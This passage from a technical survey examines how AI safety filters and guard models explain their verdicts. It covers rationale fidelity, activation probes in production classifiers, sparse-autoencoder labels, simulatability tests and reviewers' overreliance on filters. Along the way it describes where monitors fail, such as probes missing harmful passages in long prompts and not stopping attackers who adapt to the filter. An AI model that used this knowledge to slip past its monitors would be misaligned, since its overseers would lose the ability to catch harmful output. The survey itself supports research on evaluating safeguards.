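These guards usually classify prompts correctly, but the evidence they give barely overlaps with the reference evidence. In one case, Octopus correctly labelled a prompt, the reasoning and the response as unsafe, but its explanations did not identify the unsafe passages.

The low scores exaggerate the problem, however, because counting shared words favours short quotations. A 60-word explanation that contained all eight words of the reference passage would score only 2 × 8 / (60 + 8), or about 24%. An explanation that paraphrased the passage perfectly could score close to zero. The measure also covers harmless texts, although it is unclear which words make a question harmless. In a fairer test, people would judge whether the explanation points to the right passage, whatever words it uses. As with LEG's word labels, even a perfect score would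 show only agreement with other models about what is harmful.

Some guards also name the category of harm, which is the shortest kind of reason. On prompts, gpt-oss-safeguard had the best F1 score for naming the category, 62.25. PolyGuard-8B scored only 16.63, although its verdicts on the same prompts were the most accurate of any guard in *TRACE*, at 91.17. Some mismatches are minor because categories such as hate speech and extremism overlap. But an operator who told blocked users only the category would often give a reason that the reference labels do not support, even when the block was right.

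Written reasons helped the researchers diagnose some errors. When gpt-oss-safeguard wrongly flagged a harmless question about investment products, its explanation described a general overview as unqualified financial advice. The model also passed some crude sexual material because it treated the comic, fictional framing as harmless. A developer who read these explanations could write a clearer policy on each point and run the guard again. The rerun would test the explanation, because the clearer policy should also fix similar cases if the misreading caused the error.

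### Rationales written on request

Guard models are slow when they write out their reasoning. In Na's tests, GuardReasoner-VL took about 10 seconds per verdict, while a guard that wrote no reasoning took 68 milliseconds. Na accepts that people can audit a rationale even if it does not affect the verdict, and suggests that operators generate one only when somebody asks for it.

*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) introduces a guard called LR-Guard that works this way. It learns from Arbiter, but replaces the two written cases and the deliberation with 32 special tokens after the prompt: eight for the harmless reading, eight for the harmful one and 16 for comparing them. The guard processes all of them at once, and training pushes its internal states at these tokens to resemble Arbiter's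 states when Arbiter writes the corresponding text. LR-Guard then gives its verdict and lists any unsafe phrases.

In LR-Guard, a second component writes out the reasons on request, using the prompt and the states at the special tokens. It does this after the verdict, and the guard never receives the text. On a data-centre chip, LR-Guard took 0.5 seconds per prompt, or 2.8 seconds with written reasons, while Arbiter took 9.8 seconds. The two were about equally accurate.

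Islam and colleagues compared the reconstructed reasons with the ones Arbiter had written for the same prompts. Their similarity in meaning was between 0.83 and 0.89, where 1 is the maximum. One annotator also read 100 examples and judged that most preserved Arbiter's reasoning.

This similarity is not evidence of fidelity, because Arbiter did not make LR-Guard's decision. When the two guards disagree about a prompt, a perfect copy of Arbiter's reasons would support the verdict that LR-Guard rejected. The annotator checked for this and found that the reconstructed deliberation generally agreed with LR-Guard's verdict, but a component that had learned to write good defences of verdicts would also pass that check.

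Another experiment shows that LR-Guard uses information in its internal states at the special tokens to reach its verdict. Islam and colleagues replaced those states with states from a different prompt. LR-Guard generally became less confident of the correct verdict when the other prompt had the opposite label, and more confident on average when it had the same label.

It remains unclear whether the written reasons describe that information. The component that writes them also has access to the prompt, and might produce most of the text from the prompt alone, much as Arbiter would. The researchers could settle this by repeating the replacement experiment and requesting the written reasons each time. If the reasons changed along with the verdict, they would depend on the same internal states. If only the verdict changed, the reasons would be describing the prompt instead of the guard's decision.

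## Explanations drawn from a model's internal activations

The reasons a guard writes may not match the calculation behind its verdict, so some developers instead examine a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token. A probe might give the question about the stalled process a score of 0.93 for "violent intent". That score explains a block only if "violent intent" correctly describes what the probe measured and the verdict depended on that property.

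### Training a probe and using it as a filter

To train a probe, developers collect conversations labelled harmful or harmless, run the language model on them and save the activations. They then fit a weight for each number in the list, so that the weighted sum is high for harmful conversations and low for harmless ones:

score = σ(w · x + b)

x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. σ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. For example, a sum of 2.6 becomes 0.93.

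The probe in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* reads every layer of the model and updates its score with each token, so it can stop an answer partway through. Scoring each token complicates training, because each label applies to a whole conversation and many harmful conversations begin harmlessly. If two conversations shared an opening but only one turned harmful, ordinary training would push the score for the opening towards 0.5. Anthropic's method gives most weight to the positions where the probe's harm score is highest, so the probe can give a harmless opening a low score with almost no penalty. Training also averages the scores over 16 tokens, so that a single high-scoring token is not enough to flag the whole text.

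Probes add little computation because they use activations the language model has already computed. According to the paper, a probe on all layers of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion operations.

In Anthropic's full system, the probe screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a guard model. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the guard at 0.45. When Anthropic measured the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the guard, and the system flagged 0.05%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the same two stages for blocking cyberattacks.

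*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind also uses probes against cyberattacks in public versions of Gemini. The paper also describes a filter that allows prompts with a probe score below a lower threshold, blocks those above an upper threshold and sends the rest to a language model. In the paper's tests, using the language model on 8% of prompts gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

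Probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. If a probe averages its scores over a 10,000-token prompt in which the 50 tokens of a harmful passage score 5 and the rest score −1, the average is −0.97 and the probe misses the passage. Kramár and colleagues reduced this problem by using probes that rely on the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average over the whole prompt, but their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the filter.

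When a probe serves as the filter, its score is the reason for the block or referral. But the score may not measure what its name suggests, because the name comes from the training labels. Anthropic trained one of its probes on the scores of another classifier, so a high score meant roughly that an exchange resembled those the other classifier had scored as harmful. A probe trained on data in which only violent requests contained "kill" might just detect that word. Anthropic's probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, perhaps because it responded partly to the requests' subject matter.

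### Finding features and labelling them

Developers who train a probe must choose the property in advance. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, finds properties without labels. It is a small network that rewrites a list of activations as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, then tries to rebuild the original from it:

f = TopK(W x + b)

x̂ = V f + c

TopK keeps the largest k entries and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts the weights W and V and the constants b and c to make the rebuilt list x̂ as close as possible to the original list x. Each entry in f is called a feature, and researchers hope that each feature represents a single concept.

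*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) used lists of features 64 times as long as the original lists of activations and kept 32 entries in each. At that ratio, a model with 4,096 activations per token would have 262,144 features in each layer, too many for people to label.

Software therefore collects passages in which a feature is active and prompts a language model to describe what they have in common. This description, such as "requests for help with violence", becomes the feature's label. To test the label, a language model tries to predict from it when the feature is active. In the detection test, the model picks out the passages that activate the feature. In the fuzzing test, it is given passages with certain tokens marked and judges whether the marks show where the feature was active. In simulation,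 an older test that takes more computation, the model estimates the feature's activity, and the software compares these estimates with the real values.

All of these scores depend on which passages are used. Suppose a feature is active on every use of "kill" and gets the label "violence". If nearly all the test passages that contain "kill" are violent, the label will predict the feature's activity well, but it will fail on questions about how to kill a computer process. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), scores were significantly lower on randomly chosen passages than on a mixture that included the passages that activated the feature most strongly. The features still outperformed the alternatives, and the paper argues that small random samples underestimate how good the labels are.

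### Whether the model uses what a probe can read

A moderator might see the message "Blocked because the feature 'violent intent' was active." This implies that violent intent can be read from the guard's activations, that the guard used it to reach the verdict, and that "violent intent" describes the feature correctly. Testers can check the first claim by measuring a probe's accuracy on new prompts, and the third by scoring the label on varied text. Neither test shows that the guard used the feature, because a guard may use only some of the information in its activations. For example, a probe might detect British spelling even if spelling never affected a verdict.

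To find out whether the guard uses a property, testers have to change the guard's internal state while keeping the prompt the same, then see whether the verdict changes. They can add or subtract the pattern of activations associated with the property (steering). They can also copy in activations from a different prompt (activation patching), as Islam and colleagues did with LR-Guard. Na's probe of a reasoning guard, on its own, measured only what could be read from the activations, not whether the guard used it. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also treats features as hypotheses to test by experiment.

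*Detection Without Correction* (2026) studied probes that detect when a language model is about to make a false statement. Steering the activations with these probes did not correct the answers in any of the seven models tested. The models may not have used the information the probes detected, but the steering could also have been too weak or in the wrong place. A large enough change to the activations might also alter a verdict by disrupting the model in general, so testers should compare any successful intervention with random changes of the same size.

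### Tracing a safety verdict through the layers

Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues applied both methods to safety judgements in *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026). They told three models that accept images and text to answer "Yes" if an image and a prompt were safe together and "No" otherwise. Neither the image nor the prompt was meant to be harmful on its own. One image shows a railing at the edge of a drop and is paired with either "Can I stand behind the railing?" or "Can I stand beyond the railing?" The dataset has 57 pairs of examples that differ in a word or number and 60 pairs that use the same prompt with different images.

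The researchers ran the model on both versions and recorded its activations. They then ran the unsafe version again, replacing the activations for one token at one layer with those from the safe version. For image pairs, they replaced the activations for the edited region together. They measured the effect as

recovery = (P_patched − P_unsafe) / (P_safe − P_unsafe)

where each P is the probability the model gives to "safe". If P_unsafe is 0.1, P_safe is 0.9 and patching produces 0.7 (invented figures), recovery is 0.75.

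Patching the changed word had almost its full effect in the early layers and almost none in the late ones. For the last token of the input, from which the model predicts its answer, the effect instead grew from almost none to almost full. In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which has 64 layers numbered from zero, patching that token on the text pairs gave an average recovery of 0.43 at layer 44 and 0.69 at layer 45. This change happened at different depths in the other two models, and image pairs showed a similar pattern. The researchers could also change a verdict by steering with the average difference in activations between the safe and unsafe versions of other pairs, so part of the signal is common to many examples.

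They then used that average difference as a probe on the last token. The table gives the AUC, where 1 means the probe ranks every safe case above every unsafe one and 0.5 is chance. Cases are classed as safe or unsafe by the model's own verdict in two columns and by the human annotators' label in the other two.

| Model | Model's verdict, text pairs | Safety label, text pairs | Model's verdict, image pairs | Safety label, image pairs |
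|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.997 | 0.94 | 0.979 | 0.82 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.982 | 0.92 | 0.940 | 0.75 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.000 | 0.84 | 0.995 | 0.78 |

The verdict figures come from the first layer where patching the last token gave an average recovery above 0.5, and the label figures come from the final layer. Random directions typically scored between 0.61 and 0.73 against the verdict.

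The researchers built the probe from the annotators' labels, yet it predicted the model's verdicts better than it predicted those labels. When the model misclassified a case, the internal signal tended to be wrong as well. A moderator who sees "unsafe" from both a guard and a probe of this kind therefore does not have two independent pieces of evidence. If the guard misclassified the question about the stalled process, the probe would probably repeat the mistake. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues point out that a correct judgement might still be present in a part of the model that this probe did not measure.

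For image pairs, the probe seems to have been able to read Qwen's verdict from the last token at layers where patching that token's activations could not yet change the verdict. The probe's AUC first exceeded 0.9 at layer 40, but patching the token at layer 43 still gave an average recovery of only 0.09.

The patching results cover only pairs that a model had judged correctly, so they don't show how wrong verdicts arise. There were between 15 and 36 such pairs for each model and type of pair. Patching shows that certain activations can change a verdict, not that they are necessary for it. In 46 of the 60 image pairs, the images also differed outside the intended region. A model that answers open-ended questions may also work differently from one told to answer "Yes" or "No".

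### Convincing patterns without a learned concept

People can also find a clear meaning in activations that have none, or have a different one. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons, each a single number in BERT's activations. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, and those from novels described people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone who had seen only the Quora questions could have confidently labelled the neuron "song meanings".

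Two annotators looked for patterns in the ten sentences that most strongly activated each neuron or random direction (an arbitrary weighted sum of neurons). Both found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons and 27 of 33 random directions, but they agreed on a pattern in only 4 of 29 groups of randomly chosen sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to BERT giving similar activations to similar sentences. The top ten sentences for any direction will therefore often resemble each other, and they will differ from one dataset to another.

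Along some directions in BERT's activations, however, the frequency of a particular word rose or fell steadily. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), a survey, takes this as a sign that meaningful directions exist despite the illusion. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons which predict one specific next token should behave more consistently, especially when researchers test them on varied text, but accepts that the illusion could still occur. Another reply is that sparse autoencoder features get better label scores than individual neurons or random directions.

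Heap and colleagues tested whether good label scores show that a model has learned something. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with randomised parameters, much as Adebayo and colleagues had randomised image classifiers. In many settings, labels for the randomised models scored about as well as labels for the trained models. In a control that gave each token fresh random numbers every time it appeared, the scores were close to chance.

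The labels for a randomised model can still be correct, even though they don't describe anything the model learned. The model processes the token "kill" consistently, so a sparse autoencoder can find a feature for it and a language model can label that feature accurately. Heap and colleagues found that features in randomised models tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those in trained models responded to a wider range in later layers. The aggregate label scores did not reflect this difference.

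Other results are more favourable to label scores. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study in which label scores distinguished trained models from random ones when the models had a single layer. In their own experiments, the gap between trained and random models was larger for the smallest models than for the largest. They also cite work on chess in which sparse autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. They recommend continuing to use sparse autoencoders, but comparing their features with those from a randomised model and measuring how abstract the features are.

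A filter's developer could run these checks on a feature labelled "violent intent". Harmless prompts about killing processes, weeds and time would show whether the feature only detects the word "kill", and a randomised copy of the filter would show whether such a feature appears without any learning. The developer could then set the feature to zero while the filter reads the question about the stalled process. If this changed the verdict to "safe", but removing other equally active features left it "unsafe", the developer would have good evidence that the filter had used the "violent intent" feature.

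## Whether readers understand the filter better

Even when a developer has confirmed that a filter uses its "violent intent" feature, a moderator who sees only that name still has to work out what it implies about how the filter will treat the next prompt. Understandability is how well people can do this, so it has to be tested with readers.

### Predicting the next verdict

In a forward-prediction test, readers study some of a filter's past verdicts and then predict its verdicts on new prompts. They do this with and without explanations of the past verdicts, and the score is

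gain = accuracy of predictions with explanations − accuracy without them

In the counterfactual version, readers see a prompt and the filter's verdict on it, then predict what the filter would decide after a stated change to the prompt. Any explanation they get is about the original prompt.

Suppose readers learn that the filter blocked "How do I kill a stalled computer process?" and must predict whether it will also block "How do I kill the lights?" A reader who also knows that "kill" caused the first block will probably predict a second, since the filter has already blocked one harmless use of the word. A reader without that explanation might go by common sense and predict that the filter will allow the question.

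The second reader could be right. In the invented SHAP example, "process" lowered the score from 0.90 to 0.60, still above the blocking threshold of 0.50. If "lights" lowers it to 0.30, the filter allows the new question. The explanation was true of the first question, which the filter would have allowed without "kill". It misled the reader about the new question because it left out the effect of the other words. A reader who knew that "process" had lowered the score could at least have asked whether "lights" would lower it more.

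The same explanation can still help on other prompts. These verdicts are also invented:

| New prompt | Filter's verdict | Prediction from "'kill' caused the block" | Prediction from common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I kill the lights? | Allow | Block | Allow |
| How do I kill the weeds in my garden? | Block | Block | Allow |
| How do I kill a frozen browser tab? | Block | Block | Allow |
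| How do I kill my neighbour? | Block | Block | Block |
| How do I terminate a stalled process? | Allow | Allow | Allow |

The explanation leads to four correct predictions and common sense to three, a gain of 20 percentage points. With more prompts like the first one, the explanation would do worse than common sense. Testers therefore need to choose prompts like those their readers will face.

### Explanations that give away the verdict

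Suppose testers show readers the rationale "The user requests instructions for killing, which the policy prohibits" and ask what the filter decided about that prompt. Nearly everyone will answer "block", even people who have learned nothing about the filter, because the rationale reveals the decision. The large gain in accuracy therefore doesn't show that readers understand the filter better.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, avoided this by explaining one set of cases and testing people on another. Their participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In the forward test, participants studied 16 cases with a model's predictions and then predicted its output on 16 or 32 new ones. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations and predicted the new ones again. In the counterfactual test, participants saw explanations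 for the original inputs and predicted the model's output on altered versions. Half the alterations left the model's prediction unchanged, so anyone who just repeated the original prediction would be right half the time.

Readers can also score well without considering how the filter works. If a filter is right about 95% of prompts, someone who correctly judges whether each prompt is harmful will predict 95% of its verdicts. Hase and Bansal therefore used equal numbers of correct and incorrect model predictions of each kind, so such a person would score 50%.

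Sometimes testers want to know whether a rationale helps readers make sense of the very case it explains, and then they can't separate the two sets. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, propose a correction for this situation. A language model stands in for the reader and predicts the output from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. If the explanation alone is enough, the case counts as leaking. The score is

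½ × (average gain on leaking cases + average gain on the other cases)

where the gain comes from adding the explanation to the input. Suppose 90 of 100 rationales leak and raise accuracy by 40 points, while the other ten lower it by 10 points. The plain average is a gain of 35 points, but the corrected score is 15.

Hase and colleagues estimate that explanations written by people leak about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another, and they do not regard leaking as a fault. In the second dataset, the remaining 3% would determine half the score, so a few odd cases could change it considerably. Most of a guard's rationales end by stating that a request is harmful or harmless, so they probably leak about as often, which makes testing readers on new prompts the safer design.

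### Results for other models

Hase and Bansal tested explanations of two classifiers, one that labels film reviews as positive or negative and one that predicts from personal records whether someone earns more than $50,000. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. The first two columns of figures group the responses by type of data, and the last two by type of test.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Personal records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
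|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME's feature scores | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| A rule under which the prediction rarely changes (Anchor) | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| A similar case from the training data | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Edits that reverse the prediction | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four together | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these changes were statistically significant: LIME on personal records and the similar case in the counterfactual test. About one in 20 would be significant by chance alone. No method clearly helped with text, which is what most filters for language models check, but the margins of error were mostly between 8 and 13 points, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but participants also saw the same cases a second time. A control group that saw the cases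 twice without explanations would have shown how much the second look contributed.

Studies of image models have had similarly mixed results. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* describes earlier research in which highlighting image regions did not help people predict the answers of a model that answers questions about pictures. For *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 950 participants in total. In one task, people saw four heat maps of the same photograph, each for a different possible class. They chose the class they thought the model had predicted, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

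One of the models, BagNet, adds up the evidence in each heat map and predicts the class with the highest total, so its prediction can be worked out from the maps. But participants often could not tell which map had the highest total. On photographs of birds, they identified BagNet's prediction only 50.4% of the time when it was correct and 30.0% when it was wrong. With GradCAM, a method that computes heat maps for an existing model, they identified 69.2% of correct predictions and 53.6% of wrong ones.

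Participants also tried to pick the correct class from the heat maps. With GradCAM heat maps of bird images, they succeeded 71.2% of the time when the model had been right, but 26.4% when it had been wrong, which is close to guessing. The heat maps therefore gave almost no help with wrong verdicts, which are where moderators need the most help with a filter.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied a counterfactual test to written explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When asked whether it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca, GPT-4 said yes and explained that people in Muslim-majority Morocco do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 said that it is not hard to find.

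Chen and colleagues generated ten related questions for each explanation and had three people judge which answer, if any, the explanation implied. When it implied an answer, the model's actual answer matched between 77% and 84% of the time, depending on the model and on whether it wrote its explanation before or after answering. As a check, the researchers made a model justify the answer it had rejected, and the match rate fell from 83% to 38%.

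These figures don't show how much explanations helped, because nobody predicted the answers without one. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) added that comparison and found that explanations improved the predictions of both people and language models. The gain averaged about 30 points for a weaker language model and 15 for a stronger one, which already predicted well without help. The language models could decline to guess, so part of their gain may come from guessing more often. Reasons written after the answer helped about as much as reasoning written before it, so written reasons can help readers predict a model even if they had no influence on the answer.

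### Short explanations and complete ones

A short explanation is easier to apply to a new case, but it may leave out what decides that case. In one of Hase and Bansal's examples, a model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The explanation method Anchor gave one condition for that rating, the word "bittersweet". Participants then had to predict the model's rating of "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", which was negative. This sentence doesn't contain "bittersweet", so Anchor's rule did not help them predict its rating. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 responses were correct.

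More detail can also make people worse at predicting a model's output. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two features or eight, and participants either saw its formula or did not. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the two models gave the same rounded prices for nearly all of them. In the first two experiments, people predicted the model's prices most accurately when they saw the two-feature formula and least accurately when they saw the eight-feature one.

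Seeing the formula did not help people notice the models' errors. The models added $350,000 for each bathroom, so they greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than those who could not. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula's details distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and they corrected the prices by almost the same amount whether or not they could see the formula.

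The two-feature formula was both short and complete because the model used only two features. Filter developers can rarely give an explanation that is both. A two-word explanation of a guard model with billions of parameters is a summary, and these experiments did not test summaries. The results support building a simpler filter where one is accurate enough, but not shortening the explanation of a complicated one.

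Kim and colleagues faced this problem with ProtoTree, an image classifier that compares a photograph with stored image patches in a tree of 511 decisions. A single prediction can take up to ten steps, which overwhelmed people in pilot studies, so the researchers had participants make only the last two decisions. Participants reached the correct class 33.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree correctly, so they had no general difficulty with decision trees. They may have struggled to judge similarity, since their ratings of how closely the patches matched barely correlated with the model's.

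Readers might do better if they could ask for the details they need. In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, Zhang, Yang and Li (2023) showed 120 people images with highlights explaining the predictions of three classifiers, which made identical predictions for different reasons. The participants had to choose the classifier that would be most accurate on new images. Half then discussed the explanations with a human expert they believed was an AI system, while the other half read about the explanations for 15 minutes. The conversation significantly improved people's choices and their self-reported comprehension, while the reading significantly improved neither. A chatbot attached to a filter might explain it less well than an expert, and the chatbot's answers would also need to be tested for fidelity.

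### Feeling that one understands

People can feel that they understand a model and still predict its outputs badly. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate explanations from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" The combination of all four methods got some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve predictions. On film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, so ratings were a poor guide to whether participants would predict correctly.

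Chen and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.012) between how plausible people found an explanation and how well it predicted the model's other answers. Disagreement among raters does not account for this result, because different people's plausibility ratings had a correlation of 0.388. Chen and colleagues warn that training a model to produce explanations people approve of may not make those explanations predict its answers any better.

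Feedback can lower people's confidence in their understanding. In Kim and colleagues' studies, participants rated their understanding of the method at 3.7 on average after reading about it and 3.8 after the task, on a scale where 3 meant fair and 4 meant good. The average fell to 3.5 after they learned their scores. Several said they had done worse than they expected, and nobody said they had done better. The drop is small, but a moderator who never learns how often their predictions are wrong has no reason to revise their opinion of how well they understand the filter.

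Many evaluations of explanations still rely on ratings. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes CLUE, a method that explains a fact-checking model's uncertainty by pointing to agreements and conflicts in the evidence. People generally rated its explanations as less repetitive and more helpful. In another study in the thesis, on how people check a model's fact-checking verdicts, participants generally regarded the evidence itself as the most reliable source. Evidence about a claim can help someone decide whether a verdict is correct, but it does little to help them predict what the model will do with the next claim. For a filter, the nearest equivalents to this evidence are the prompt and the written policy, which a moderator can check without understanding the filter.

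### The missing test on safety filters

No published study appears to have tested whether a safety filter's explanations help people predict its verdicts. The closest work concerns chat models that refuse requests. *Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes scoring a model's account of its own behaviour by how well another person or program can use it to predict what the model will do. Its example is a model that refuses prompts if and only if they contain the word "bomb". This would be a poor policy, but an accurate statement of it would let an auditor predict both the needless refusals and the harmful requests that get through.

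Using language models instead of human readers could make the test cheaper. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about what an explanation implied nearly as often as people agreed with one another. But they asked only what followed from the explanation. When the task is to predict a classifier's output, a language model may ignore the explanation and classify the text itself. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, tested this on cases where half of the classifier's outputs were wrong. On several datasets, a language model told only the task and the class names predicted more than 70% of the outputs. Classifying every text correctly would have predicted only 50%, so the model must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's wrong outputs. Explanations improved predictions only slightly for three of the four language models tested.

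Hiding the class names did not solve the problem. When the researchers replaced the names with labels such as "Class_1", the best-scoring explanation was one that only named the class, because it revealed what each label stood for. A filter test that replaced "unsafe" with "Class_1" would have the same weakness if the explanations mentioned violence. Poché and colleagues recommend including an explanation that only names the class as a comparison, and testing on more of the classifier's errors. Explanations helped most where the classes were easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance, so borderline prompts would probably test a filter best.

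A developer could run the human test with two randomly chosen groups of moderators. Both groups would study the same past prompts and verdicts, but only one would see the explanations. Both would then predict the filter's verdicts on 40 new prompts: ten correct blocks, ten false alarms, ten harmless prompts that it allowed and ten harmful ones that it missed. The developer should report the gain separately for each type, because an explanation that helps moderators foresee false alarms may not help them foresee missed harm. Hase and Bansal's margins of error were about ten points with roughly 200 responses per method. Halving them would take about four times as many responses, preferably by adding moderators and not just giving each one more prompts.

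## How explanations change reliance on a filter

A moderator who can predict a filter's verdicts may still accept incorrect ones. To find out whether explanations improve moderators' decisions, testers have to compare which verdicts moderators accept and overturn with and without explanations. Overall accuracy is a poor summary because explanations can raise it while making moderators worse at catching the filter's mistakes.

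### A review of 200 verdicts

Suppose a reviewer checks 200 of a filter's verdicts, of which 180 are right and 20 are wrong, and either accepts or overturns each one. These results are invented:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts accepted | 162 of 180 (90%) | 171 of 180 (95%) |
| Wrong verdicts accepted | 10 of 20 (50%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Wrong verdicts overturned | 10 | 4 |
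| Correct final decisions | 172 (86%) | 175 (87.5%) |

The operator could truthfully say that explanations made the reviewer more accurate, even though the reviewer now catches 4 of the filter's mistakes instead of 10, and catching them is the reviewer's job. The filter was right 180 times, so someone who accepted every verdict would have scored 90%, better than the reviewer did with or without explanations. Anything that makes a reviewer accept more verdicts moves their accuracy towards 90%.

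If e is the share of verdicts that are wrong, then

accuracy = (1 − e) × acceptance of right verdicts + e × (1 − acceptance of wrong verdicts)

In the example, explanations raise acceptance of right verdicts by 5 points and acceptance of wrong ones by 30. When 10% of verdicts are wrong, accuracy rises by 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 30 = 1.5 points. If half the verdicts were wrong, the same changes would lower accuracy by 12.5 points, and if 1% were wrong, they would raise it by almost 5. Overreliance affects overall accuracy less when the filter's errors are rarer, so testers should report the two acceptance rates separately.

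Whether explanations helped also depends on what each mistake costs. If all 200 verdicts were "safe", explanations led the reviewer to let through six more harmful messages and to block nine fewer harmless ones. That is a bad exchange if letting a harmful message through costs more than 1.5 times as much as a needless block. Now suppose that all 200 verdicts were blocks that users had appealed against. Accepting a wrong verdict then leaves a harmless user blocked, and overturning a right one lets a harmful request through. With explanations, nine fewer harmful requests get through and six more harmless users stay blocked, which many operators would consider an improvement. An operator can compare the two conditions by calculating

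total cost = harmful messages let through × cost of each + harmless messages blocked × cost of each

A study should report acceptance rates separately for blocked and allowed messages, along with how long reviewers took. It should also include a group that judges the same messages without seeing any verdict, because some people would have made the same mistakes without the filter. It also needs enough wrong verdicts, because with only 20, an acceptance rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 22 points.

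### Accepting right and wrong answers alike

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that earlier studies had reported better decisions with explanations only where the AI alone was more accurate than people working with it. In one of these studies, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. People could have improved that much just by agreeing with the AI more often.

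Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. The 1,626 participants either judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. The AI was correct on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw explanations, which were highlighted words or phrases for the reviews and short written arguments for the LSAT questions.

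Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the tasks. People judging beer reviews were right 89% of the time with the confidence score alone and 88% when the software also highlighted words that supported the AI's answer. Explanations of the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate on beer reviews and LSAT questions when the AI was right, and less accurate when it was wrong. But on book reviews, people who saw these explanations did about 5% better when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on book reviews unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing obvious mistakes led them to rely on the AI less. Participants were told after each item whether they had been right, feedback that moderators often don't get.

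A smaller experiment produced much the same pattern as the 200 verdicts. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to judge whether tutors had praised students effectively. GPT-4 labelled each example and was right 80% of the time. Sometimes participants also saw GPT-4's written reasons, highlighted words or both.

| | Tutors, label only | Tutors, label and reasons | Others, label only | Others, label and reasons |
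|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions when the AI was wrong | 66.0% | 75.0% | 75.5% | 79.7% |
| Wrong decisions when the AI was right | 20.6% | 15.6% | 13.4% | 11.5% |
| Correct decisions overall | 70.3% | 72.6% | 74.2% | 74.8% |
| Seconds per decision | 5.9 | 10.3 | 6.9 | 11.9 |

Written reasons led people to make significantly more mistakes when the AI was wrong and significantly fewer when it was right. Their overall accuracy did not change significantly, but they took over 70% longer. People took about as long with highlights as with written reasons, but highlights had no significant effect on either kind of mistake.

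Chen and colleagues count every wrong decision on a wrongly labelled example as overreliance, which exaggerates the AI's influence because many people would have made the same mistakes without it. When participants saw no label, they were still wrong about more than half of those examples (51.6% for tutors and 53.6% for the others). Each person also saw only four wrong labels in each condition.

### Why people accept wrong answers

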